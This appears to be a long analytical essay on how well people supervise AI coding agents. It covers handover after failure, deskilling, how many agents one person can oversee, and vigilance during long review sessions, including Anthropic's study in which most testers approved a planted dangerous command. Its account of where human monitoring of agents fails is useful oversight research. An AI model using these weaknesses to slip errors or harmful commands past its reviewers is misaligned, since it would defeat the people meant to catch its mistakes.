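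The stuck valve shows why the definition of failure matters. The procedure system stopped because the plant was not in the state the next step required. Someone assessing only the software would say it worked, but a crew that needed it to finish the procedure might call the stop a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning seem to have changed their minds about how to classify the result. Their 2018 table lists a null result from what appears to be this experiment under routine performance, and leaves the column for performance after a failure empty. In 2020 they presented the result as performance after a failure.

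*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should worry less about types of failure and more about what the display shows the crew, both when the automation breaks and when it performs as designed but still leads to an accident. This view is useful for interpreting recovery in the nuclear experiment, where the procedure system came to a halt and so gave the crew a clear sign of trouble. The lumberjack effect should be weaker in such cases, because the signal partly makes up for the operator's inattention.

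Coding agents can fail either way. An agent that cannot reach the shop's database may stop and report the error, much as the procedure system did. An agent that misreads the database may build a complete but wrong solution from that mistake, with nothing unusual on the screen. The nuclear result is somewhat reassuring about the first kind of failure but has little bearing on the second.

### Taking back control in the laboratory

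The best recent evidence again comes from students. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 204 undergraduates a simulated air traffic control task. The students had to find conflicts, which were pairs of aircraft that would come too close to each other, and direct one aircraft in each pair to climb. For half the students, the automation highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths and left them to judge which pairs were conflicts. For the other half, it found the conflicts and moved an aircraft itself. Over three half-hour sessions, each version dealt correctly with 24 conflicts and missed the same six.

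As predicted, students with the higher degree of automation took longer to resolve the conflicts that it missed, by 12.1 seconds (the 0.46 standard deviations mentioned above), but they did not overlook significantly more of them. They trusted the automation more, but the predicted reduction in their workload was small and not significant.

It is less clear why these students were slower. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness. The students with highlighting kept judging conflicts throughout, so they stayed in practice as well as informed. They also raised more false alarms about aircraft that would have passed safely, so some of their speed may have come from needing less evidence before they acted. Supervisors who interrupt a coding agent at the slightest doubt would also look quick, but they would lose a lot of the agent's useful work.

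The 12.1-second figure will not apply to coding agents. It comes from a task in which the right response takes a few clicks while the aircraft keep moving. A developer may need half an hour to understand a problem, so twelve seconds more or less would make no difference.

Griffiths and colleagues also tried to predict when a person would recover badly. Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student's workload was one point above that student's own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.40. An extra point of trust raised the odds by a factor of 1.36. This conflicts with the expectation that trust makes people complacent, but it would make sense if the students' trust grew as they learned which conflicts the automation tended to miss.

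In a 2022 experiment by the same laboratory, students recovered more slowly as their trust rose, and those who were not very tired recovered faster as their fatigue increased. Neither result appeared again in 2025, although the higher-automation group used the same simulator and had the same number and kind of students. Only the effect of the degree of automation on speed fitted earlier research. It would therefore be premature to cite the fatigue findings as a reason to build a coding tool that hands over less work whenever a developer reports feeling tired.

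### Losing the skill

A supervisor who has lost track of a session can catch up by reading what happened, but reading is not enough for one who has lost the ability to do the work. Skill loss develops more slowly than losing track, and it can also prevent the supervisor from recovering when the automation fails. Bainbridge predicted this for operators who only monitor. Two recent studies give more direct evidence of skill loss with AI tools, one among people who already had the skill and one among people still learning it.

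Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot polyps on the screen. After its introduction, the doctors performed some examinations with the system and some without. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

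This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. The patients may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments did not capture. The doctors were also busier in the second period, when the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and doctors find fewer adenomas when they are in a hurry.

Three months also seems short for experts to lose an ability that took them years to acquire. They may have kept the ability but changed how they looked, for instance by scanning less thoroughly because they were used to a machine pointing things out. A hospital might be able to correct a changed habit with a reminder or a few days without the system, but it would need to retrain doctors who had lost the ability. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not follow the doctors through a longer period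 without AI.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior programmers, who worked on short tasks using a Python library they did not know. Half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on debugging questions. The assistant group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

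Random assignment makes it much more likely that the assistant caused the lower scores. But the trial covered only one session, with the quiz straight afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last or how quickly people could close it. The tool was a chat assistant, so the programmers still had to handle the code themselves. A full agent would leave them less to do and perhaps less to learn from, though that is a guess. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write everything, but they chose to work that way and may have been more interested in learning to begin with.

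Both results are in the direction expected from Bainbridge's argument. Neither shows how fast skill fades, so an employer cannot use them to work out how many hours of unaided work a developer needs each month. The programming trial is more troubling for people who supervise agents, because they will have to debug an agent's work when it goes wrong.

### Taking over from an agent

In the experiments above, taking over meant doing something the operator already knew how to do. The students selected two aircraft, and the nuclear crews had to close a valve. When nobody has followed an agent's work, it is less obvious what a person would be taking over.

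Suppose the shop's agent has spent forty minutes on the double charges while the developer was in a meeting. It has changed nine files, rewritten some tests and begun to add identifiers to the stored orders. Then it stops with an error. Before deciding whether to write any code, the developer has to find out which orders already have an identifier, and whether the agent rewrote the tests because they were wrong or because its code kept failing them.

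It may be better to discard some of the agent's work than to find out what it did. Suppose the job takes H minutes by hand, the agent has correctly finished a share f of it, and understanding what it did takes U minutes. Carrying on from the agent's work takes U + (1 − f)H minutes, and starting again takes H, so carrying on is quicker only if U is less than fH. If a one-hour job is half done, the developer should discard the work unless they can understand it in under 30 minutes. This assumes that discarding the work takes no time and does no harm, which is usually true of edited files. It isn't true of the changed orders, because customers may have bought things since, and restoring yesterday's database would erase those purchases. The developer therefore has to understand what the agent did to the orders, even if they discard the file edits.

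Many developers would simply tell the agent to fix the error. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that operators in real work may not return to full manual control when automation fails, and that their experiment simplified this. Asking the agent is often sensible, particularly if the error is trivial. But the developer is then no better informed than before, and any explanation of the error comes from the agent that made it. If the second attempt fails, the developer has more unfamiliar work to read and less time to read it.

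A silent defect, such as the one behind the missing second parcel, triggers no handover. The customer's complaint may reach a colleague who had no part in the fix and must now diagnose code that no human wrote or fully read.

In the meta-analysis, harm was most likely once the automation began to choose actions. This suggests that, as a precaution, developers could ask the agent only for a diagnosis and decide on the fix themselves. They should then be better placed to take over than if they had approved a fix chosen by the agent. Permission prompts may not help in the same way, because developers can approve many commands without evaluating any of them.

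Researchers could test this by having one group of developers choose the fix and another group approve the agent's choice. They would then stop the agent halfway and time how long each group takes to reach a correct repair. They would need to put the fault in the agent's own work and leave the rest of the software intact, so that other faults don't affect the results.

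## Workload and the number of agents one person can supervise

While an agent works on the online shop's checkout, the developer may have nothing to do for ten minutes and could start a second agent on another job. In the 2000s, researchers studied how many drones or ground robots one person could run this way. They used a formula for that number and a limit on how busy the supervisor should be, and both depend on measuring workload.

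### Measuring workload

The simplest way to measure workload is to ask people about it. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a widely used questionnaire, people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task they have just finished, along with their own effort, frustration and performance. The ratings include strain that an observer would not see. But people give them from memory, and two people may rate the same workload differently, for example as 60 and 40 out of 100.

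Researchers can also give people a secondary task and measure how much of it they complete. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, suggest mental arithmetic, reading email or, for someone guiding a robot through woodland, counting nesting birds. In an experiment they report, people driving a robot did many more sums when the robot handled more of the driving. This works well in a laboratory, but in an office the sums would distract the developer from the agent and cause some of the inattention they were meant to detect.

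Another measure is the share of time a person is occupied, often called utilisation. It is easy to record but is a poor measure of effort, because a developer who scrolls through changed code without paying attention still counts as occupied.

Too little work can harm performance as well as too much, so the drop in workload that tends to come with more automation is not always a benefit. Psychologists often draw the relationship between workload and performance as an upside-down U, known as the Yerkes–Dodson law, in which people do worst when they are bored or overwhelmed. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, gives the example of a Northwest Airlines crew who flew 150 miles past their destination in 2009.

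Hart's own results were less clear-cut. Participants supervised a group of simulated unmanned vehicles through a long, quiet mission and spent most of it distracted. Some still did better than participants in an earlier, busier study, while others did worse. Those who kept their attention on the mission tended to perform better. Participants also kept themselves occupied for much longer than the mission required, so measured utilisation partly reflects how supervisors choose to fill their time.

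### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is robotics researchers' term for the number of robots one person can run at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to bring its performance back up.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive the formula by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time. If three fit, the person can look after three other robots while the first runs unattended, which makes four in total. In general:

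number of machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Olsen and Goodrich reach the same result by calculating the share of a person's time each robot takes up: interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time). If each robot takes up a quarter of the person's time, four robots take up all of it.

Suppose a coding agent runs unattended for 12 minutes and its work then takes 4 minutes to review. The developer can supervise 12/4 + 1 = 4 such agents. If the developer reviews more carefully and spends 10 minutes on each review, the number falls to 12/10 + 1 = 2.2, or about two.

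The formula assumes that the machines are identical and independent. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. A developer might supervise one agent that makes small text edits and needs attention every 5 minutes, and another whose changes to the payment code take 15 minutes to review. Even with only two agents, the first can sit idle for 10 minutes during each review.

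### Waiting for attention

Even with identical machines, two may need attention at the same moment, or one may need it without the supervisor noticing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct for this by adding waiting time to interaction time:

number of machines = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each 4-minute review in the example involves 2 minutes of waiting, the developer can supervise 12/6 + 1 = 3 agents.

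Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction with 12 participants, most of them with military or pilot training. Each supervised four simulated drones that were attacking air defences, with one of four levels of computer help. Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67% in the busier sessions. Participants' failure to notice that a drone needed them accounted for 63% of the waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones.

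The reduction was still 36% when the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. Participants who received advice on how to avoid busy periods later in the mission did particularly badly in the busier sessions, because they kept adjusting the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing. This is a reason to be cautious about dashboards that constantly recommend how to organise a queue of agents. But only three people used each version, so the differences between them are uncertain.

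These reductions are unlikely to be the same size for coding agents. An agent that stops can notify its supervisor, which should prevent many of the lapses that hurt the drone operators' performance most. But notifications take time to answer, and they don't help when an agent has gone wrong without detecting it. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the usual model ignores false alarms. A permission prompt for a harmless command is similar to a false alarm, because it takes the developer's time without improving the work.

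An agent that has finished its work can also usually wait safely, whereas a drone that waits may fly into a threat. If the developer in the example adds a fifth agent, they still complete 15 four-minute reviews an hour, so the fifth agent only lengthens the queue. For agents like this, the formula gives the number beyond which more agents add no output. Exceeding that number is wasteful but not necessarily dangerous. The risk is that the developer will rush reviews when the queue is long.

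Neglect time is also harder to measure than the formula suggests. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* first estimated it by giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long they made progress alone. These estimates were consistently too long, because people using the robots stepped in early when they saw one heading for a dead end, and set short goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited*, by Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person thinks it can. A developer who distrusts an agent may check it every three minutes when it could safely run for thirty, and so have time to supervise fewer agents than their abilities allow.

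Estimates of fan-out vary widely even among vehicles. In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell review, one person could control between 1 and 12 aircraft, or between 1 and 8 ground vehicles. Researchers at Coventry University found that five automated vehicles were a workable number for one remote supervisor. Given this variation, there is little reason to expect any of these numbers to hold for agents.

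### The 70% limit

The basic formula leaves the supervisor no spare time. In the example, four agents keep the developer busy 100% of the time. Researchers often cite a limit of about 70%, above which performance reportedly suffers. Three agents would take up 75% of the developer's time, so under that limit the developer could supervise only two.

Cummings and Mitchell cite three sources for the limit: a 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload, a 1983 book on models of human–machine interaction, and a 2007 experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight while doing other tasks. Their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16. This is good evidence that people can have too many missiles to manage, but the experiment tested only three numbers of missiles, so it would be hard to tell from it whether the limit was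 65% or 75%.

Others have since applied the limit to different jobs. Researchers at Duke University (2021) simulated the eight-hour shift of a dispatcher who had to monitor autonomous vehicles on top of the usual work, and treated a workload above 70% as an increased risk of human error. Such a simulation can estimate how busy the dispatcher would be, but not whether real dispatchers make more mistakes above 70%.

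Some limit below 100% makes sense because, in queueing theory, waits grow faster and faster as utilisation rises. In the simplest model, where jobs arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average review, where u is the share of time the developer is occupied. With 4-minute reviews, a finished job waits an average of 4 minutes if the developer is occupied half the time, about 9 minutes at 70%, and 36 minutes at 90%. With only a few agents the waits are shorter, because an agent that is waiting does not produce more work to review. The model has no threshold at 70%. The right limit depends on how much harm a delay does, which is much greater for a missile in flight than for a finished coding job.

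The direction of the effect should therefore carry over, but the 70% figure needs a separate justification for each job. Developers could probably work well above 70% if delay were the only concern, but fatigue may be a better reason for a limit. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an eight-month study at a US technology company in which generative AI brought a surge in productivity along with fatigue, burnout and worse decisions. This suggests that heavy use has downsides, but it doesn't show what share of the day people can spend reviewing before their judgement suffers.

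### Why review time is not fixed

A manager needs a figure for interaction time to use the formula. Olsen and Goodrich warned that this time rises as one person takes on more robots. With agents, it also depends on how much work there is to review and how thoroughly the supervisor chooses to review it.

Longer runs usually leave more to read. Suppose a developer needs 2 minutes to remember what a job was about and another minute for every 6 minutes of the agent's work. A 12-minute run takes 4 minutes to review, which gives the same four agents as before. An hour-long run takes 12 minutes to review, so the developer can supervise six agents, not the 16 a manager would calculate by assuming that the review still took 4 minutes. However long the runs become, the number never rises above seven. An agent that can work alone for longer therefore increases fan-out much less than the formula gives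 with a fixed review time, unless its work also becomes quicker to check.

The two minutes spent remembering the job are time lost to switching. Olsen and Wood include this time in interaction time, and Crandall and colleagues note that a robot's performance may keep falling while the operator catches up. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure it separately because mouse clicks do not show when a person has understood a new situation. Their participants switched between similar drones in the same mission. A developer who moves from the checkout to a data migration and then to a mobile app probably needs more time at each switch, so the drone results likely overstate how many agents one developer can supervise.

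Neglect time is also uncertain, because an agent's performance can fall long before it stops. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace where errors began in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error began 18% of the way through a run, and the median delay before it showed was 67% of the run. If a 12-minute run followed this pattern, the agent would go wrong after about two minutes, and the error would not show for another eight. By the robotics definition, the agent's neglect time would be about two minutes, although the developer would see it working for twelve. The time until an agent stops is therefore a poor substitute for neglect time, but the study covered only failed runs, so it does not establish how long a typical agent can safely run.

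The biggest problem is that supervisors can choose how carefully to review. An operator who redirects a drone can usually see whether it is back on course, but a developer can approve an agent's work after reading it for ten minutes or for one, and the screen may look the same either way. With one-minute reviews, the formula gives 12/1 + 1 = 13 agents, but that number is useful only if a one-minute review finds enough of the errors.

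### What reviewers missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured both review time and accuracy. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once, asking the agent to put a pizza in an online basket, list a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the attempts that finished, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were wrong. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

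Every participant ran the jobs at the same time, so the study cannot show how many of these errors people would have caught with one agent. It does illustrate how hard it can be to return to an agent's work after switching away. Participants wanted to do other things while the agent worked, but found its long record tedious to go through when they came back. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back".

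The second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants recognized the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. Tasks took nearly nine minutes on average with the list and six and a half with the flowchart. This comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks and the times include participants thinking aloud.

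In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions and compared it with the ordinary one. New participants each judged eight finished results, half of them wrong, and were asked to spend about five minutes on each result. They took an average of 233 seconds per result and judged 73% correctly with the ordinary interface, compared with 221 seconds and 77% with the new one.

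The published figures imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each interface. The new interface scored slightly higher only because participants rejected two correct results with the ordinary one. When they accepted a wrong result, they were also more confident with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6). The study was too small to rule out a real improvement in accuracy, but it gives no reason to think that the new interface would let one person safely supervise more agents.

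Reviews of just under four minutes match the example, in which each agent runs for 12 minutes and the developer can supervise four agents. But the developer would accept nearly half of the wrong results if the agents' errors were as hard to spot as those in the study. The real share could be higher, because many participants checked the answer by doing the task themselves, and several would not do so in everyday life. It could be lower for code with good tests.

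### Reviewing only some of the work

A supervisor could save time by reviewing only the results most likely to be wrong. How well this works depends on how well the agent's confidence ratings predict its errors, as well as on its accuracy. Suppose two agents each get 80 of 100 jobs right, and a company will tolerate five wrong results, so its reviewer has to find 15 of the 20 errors. One agent gives useful confidence ratings, and 15 of its errors are among the 30 jobs it is least sure about. The other's ratings are unrelated to its errors, so the reviewer has to check about 75 jobs to find 15. At 10 minutes per review, reviewing takes an average of 3 minutes per job for the first agent and 7.5 for the second. If each job runs for 12 minutes, one person can supervise five agents of the first kind but only two or three of the second.

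This calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error in the work they check. If they accepted 11 of every 24 wrong results, as in the third Magentic-UI study, about nine of the 20 errors would remain even if they reviewed all 100 jobs. With either agent, the company could not get down to five errors by giving each reviewer fewer agents unless the reviews themselves improved.

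## Watching for rare errors over long sessions

In the last of the Magentic-UI studies, half of the results were wrong, but most of what a coding agent does in a working day is harmless. Its supervisor may approve dozens of commands before one appears that would delete customer records. Automation-era research gives two reasons to expect the supervisor to miss that command. People detect fewer signals the longer they watch, and they detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare.

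### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943 Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He built a simple laboratory version of the job, now known as the clock test, and published the results in 1948.

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the set-up. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white surface, one step every second, and had to report when it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, so at most about one step in a hundred was a signal.

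Participants who watched for two hours without a break missed many more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low. Others watched for half an hour, rested for half an hour and watched again, and the rest restored their performance completely. One group was also waiting for a telephone call, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Their detection then rose sharply. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. The experimenter had warned them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but the warning made no difference.

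The last two results are hard to reconcile. The danger zone didn't help, although it should have if people had simply stopped trying. The telephone call did help, which is hard to explain if they had run out of some capacity. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, group the call with the rest break as an interruption, which suggests that the change of routine mattered more than the encouragement. By analogy, a developer might gain more from an interruption than from a reminder to be careful.

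The half-hour limit that Bainbridge took from this research is only approximate. Shalev describes a drop after the first half hour, and Hemmerich and colleagues describe a steep drop during it. The way researchers report their data may explain the difference. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) compared 37 studies and noted that many gave detection rates for blocks of 10, 20 or 30 minutes, partly because signals were too rare to calculate a percentage for shorter periods. With half-hour blocks, a drop in the twelfth minute becomes obvious only in the second half hour.

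Teichner also found that the loss depended on the signal. For static signals, such as a spot of light, it was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. It was larger for signals that the eye had to follow, such as a moving pointer, which he attributed to tired eyes. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline at all if the signal stays in view. A permission prompt is static and stays on the screen until the developer answers it, so this evidence suggests that people reading prompts would show little decline.

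### Sensitivity and criterion

Vigilance researchers took up signal detection theory in the early 1960s. They could then distinguish an inability to see signals from a reluctance to report them, because the theory has researchers count false alarms as well as hits.

Suppose a developer judges how dangerous each command looks. Dangerous commands look worse on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The developer rejects any command that looks worse than a certain level. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the developer's cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. If both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, then:

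d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here "hits" is the share of dangerous commands that the developer rejects, and "false alarms" is the share of harmless commands that the developer also rejects. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

A developer who rejects 84% of dangerous commands and 16% of harmless ones has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a criterion (c) of 0. Suppose this developer later rejects only 50% of dangerous commands and 2.3% of harmless ones. Sensitivity is still 2, meaning the developer can tell the two kinds apart as well as before, but the criterion has risen to 1, and the developer misses about three times as many dangerous commands.

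Researchers have argued for sixty years about whether sensitivity or the criterion changes during a long watch. As Klein and Feltmate recount, two of the first studies to use signal detection theory, both from 1963, reached opposite conclusions. By the 1970s, most results suggested that the criterion became stricter. Sensitivity seemed to fall only when people had to compare signals with a remembered standard and events came at least once every 2.5 seconds. Then a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions.

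Thomson and colleagues later objected that false alarms in many modern experiments are close to zero from the start. If people become stricter, their hits fall but their false alarms barely can, so the formula gives a lower sensitivity. In their own experiment, people looked for words that named four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included lures, which named creatures without four legs and were easier to mistake for targets. When Thomson and colleagues compared responses to the targets with responses to the lures alone, they found that people had become stricter but their sensitivity had not fallen.

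Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the older literature. Klein and Feltmate agree, but they also accept that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artefact of very few false alarms or of complete lapses of attention. The shift to a stricter criterion is therefore the better established result. It is also the result to expect from developers, who see prompts much less often than once every 2.5 seconds.

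### Why people miss more of the rarer errors

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rarer. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which participants saw a row of six discs every two seconds and looked for rows with one slightly larger disc. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained such a disc. When larger discs were more common, people found a greater share of them and raised more false alarms. The rise in both suggests that people needed less evidence to report a target when they expected more targets.

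Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, draw on a model in which people searching for rare targets require more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner, but their sensitivity does not change. Similarly, a developer who has not seen a dangerous command for months might approve a command after reading only its first few words.

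Some of the apparent decline within a session may also come from participants learning how rare the signals are. In many experiments, they practise with frequent signals and then face rare ones. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies in which participants tended to report too many signals at first, and then to reduce their reports towards the true number.

This complicates Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion of testing supervisors with planted errors. If planted errors are more common than real ones, the test will overstate how well supervisors usually catch errors. But planted errors may also improve supervision by giving people a reason to keep looking. Airports already add simulated weapons to the X-ray images that baggage screeners check.

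### Is the decline a product of the laboratory?

Hancock (2013), in *In search of vigilance*, calls the vigilance decrement "iatrogenic", a medical term for illness caused by treatment. He argues that experimenters create the decline by forcing people to monitor something they would not choose to watch. On this view, paying less attention is an appropriate adaptation, and designers are responsible for improving the situation by building systems that don't need such monitoring.

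Teichner had complained much earlier that the decline was "more presumed than established". Most experiments gave participants hardly any practice. Few measured how well participants could detect the signal before the watch began, so nobody could be sure how much their detection had declined.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues count 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in Medline, but only four from real working settings. A brief wartime report found that radar operators' detection dropped after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 radar operators found no drop. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour caught as many simulated threats as colleagues limited to 20 minutes. In Norwegian breast screening, radiologists' cancer detections fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases after a break, while their false alarms fell by about 19%.

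Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then analysed the work of 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. Screening detected cancer in 0.82% of the women, so the target was about as rare as a skip in Mackworth's test. The share of cancers that experts found did not change measurably over 200 cases without a break, more than two hours' work for most of them. Over those cases, the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. In half of the trial, two experts read each batch in opposite orders. Recalls fell for both, so differences between the women are unlikely to explain the fall.

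These experts became quicker and stricter, as expected from the laboratory findings, but they did not miss measurably more cancers. Unlike Mackworth's participants, they set their own pace and took breaks when they chose.

There are several replies to Hancock, though none is decisive. Hemmerich and colleagues point to missed threats at security checks and to rail and air accidents as signs that the problem exists outside the laboratory. But inattention can cause an accident without having built up over time.

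*Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* is more directly relevant. Participants had to respond to most items and hold back on rare ones. Over four blocks of trials, their success at holding back fell from 59% to 50% when the task was demanding, and stayed at about 65% when it was easier. If boredom were the only cause, performance on the easier version should have fallen at least as much. However, both versions were laboratory tasks that the participants hadn't chosen. Klein and Feltmate add that rats and jumping spiders also decline over time, and that caffeine reduced the spiders' decline. Resentment of the experimenter is unlikely to explain the decline in spiders, although their task was also imposed on them.

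The decline seems real when people have to keep watching at a pace set by a machine, but the mammography results are good evidence that looking for rare targets over long sessions does not always cause it. A developer answering permission prompts has some of the radiologists' advantages, since the prompt waits and the developer can take a break. But the prompt interrupts the developer's other work, whereas examining images is the radiologist's job.

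### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people catch dangerous permission prompts, in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

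Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught six of the 116 it allowed, so adding human review to auto mode would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

With this many testers, sampling error in the overall rate is only about two percentage points either way. The testers also did poorly before any decline began. If all of them had done as well as the early ones, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and missed 874. Vigilance experiments normally use signals that people rarely miss at the beginning, so shorter watches can preserve most of their performance, but shorter sessions would not have prevented most of these testers' misses.

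Anthropic presents the experiment alongside the earlier figures from ordinary use, where users approved 97% of prompts and rejected 39% of plans. It suggests that many users click through prompts by reflex but scrutinise plans more. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for prompts at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

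That may be true, but the two percentages are weak evidence for it. A plan is much more likely to need changing than a command is to be dangerous, so a person who read both with equal care would still reject more plans. Developers can also reject a good plan because they prefer another. The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off.

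The 97% approval rate is more useful as a limit on false alarms. If users reject 3% of prompts and nearly all prompts are harmless, they cannot be rejecting much more than 3% of the harmless ones. If the testers had a similar false-alarm rate, they rejected dangerous commands more than four times as often as harmless ones. Their d′ would be about 0.8, which is low but above the zero expected if everyone were clicking blindly.

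Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the language model that graded the sessions judged them correctly, people do approve harmful commands in their own projects, but these figures don't measure how many they caught. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

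### What the fall from 17% to 5% could mean

Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor placed the command at random. If the placement was not random, testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Suppose careful testers always catch 20% of dangerous commands and hurried testers always catch 5%. If four-fifths of the testers who see the command early are careful, that group catches 17%. If only hurried testers get past 50 prompts, the late group catches 5%. This reproduces the published decline without any change in anyone's attention. The example is extreme, but milder sorting of this kind could account for part of the drop. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had a similar problem because the experts they studied chose how long to work, so they repeated their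 analysis using only sessions above a given length. Anthropic could likewise restrict the comparison to testers who eventually answered more than 50 prompts.

The size of the late group also matters, and Anthropic does not report it. If the group had 100 people, five of them caught the command, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 11%. That whole range is below 17%, but the drop could be modest or nearly total.

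Even if individual testers did get worse, we can't tell from the hit rate alone whether they lost sensitivity or became more reluctant to reject commands. Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for the testers. The table assumes that they rejected 3% of harmless commands early in the session, in line with the figure from ordinary use, and shows two possibilities for the later part.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
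|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early in the session** | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| **After 50 prompts, false alarms unchanged** | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| **After 50 prompts, fewer false alarms** | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |

By the end, the testers can hardly tell dangerous commands from harmless ones if their false-alarm rate stays at 3%. If it falls to 0.5%, they can distinguish them as well as at the start, but they reject almost nothing. These d′ values assume normal curves, and at such low rates a small change in false alarms changes them a lot.

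The missing false-alarm rate should be easy to measure, because a session contains only one dangerous command but may contain dozens of harmless ones. Among 10,000 harmless prompts from late in the sessions, a 3% false-alarm rate would mean 300 rejections and a 0.5% rate would mean 50. A better version of the study would borrow the idea of lures from Thomson and colleagues by including commands that look alarming but do no harm, such as deleting a temporary folder. This would keep the false-alarm rate high enough that it had room to fall.

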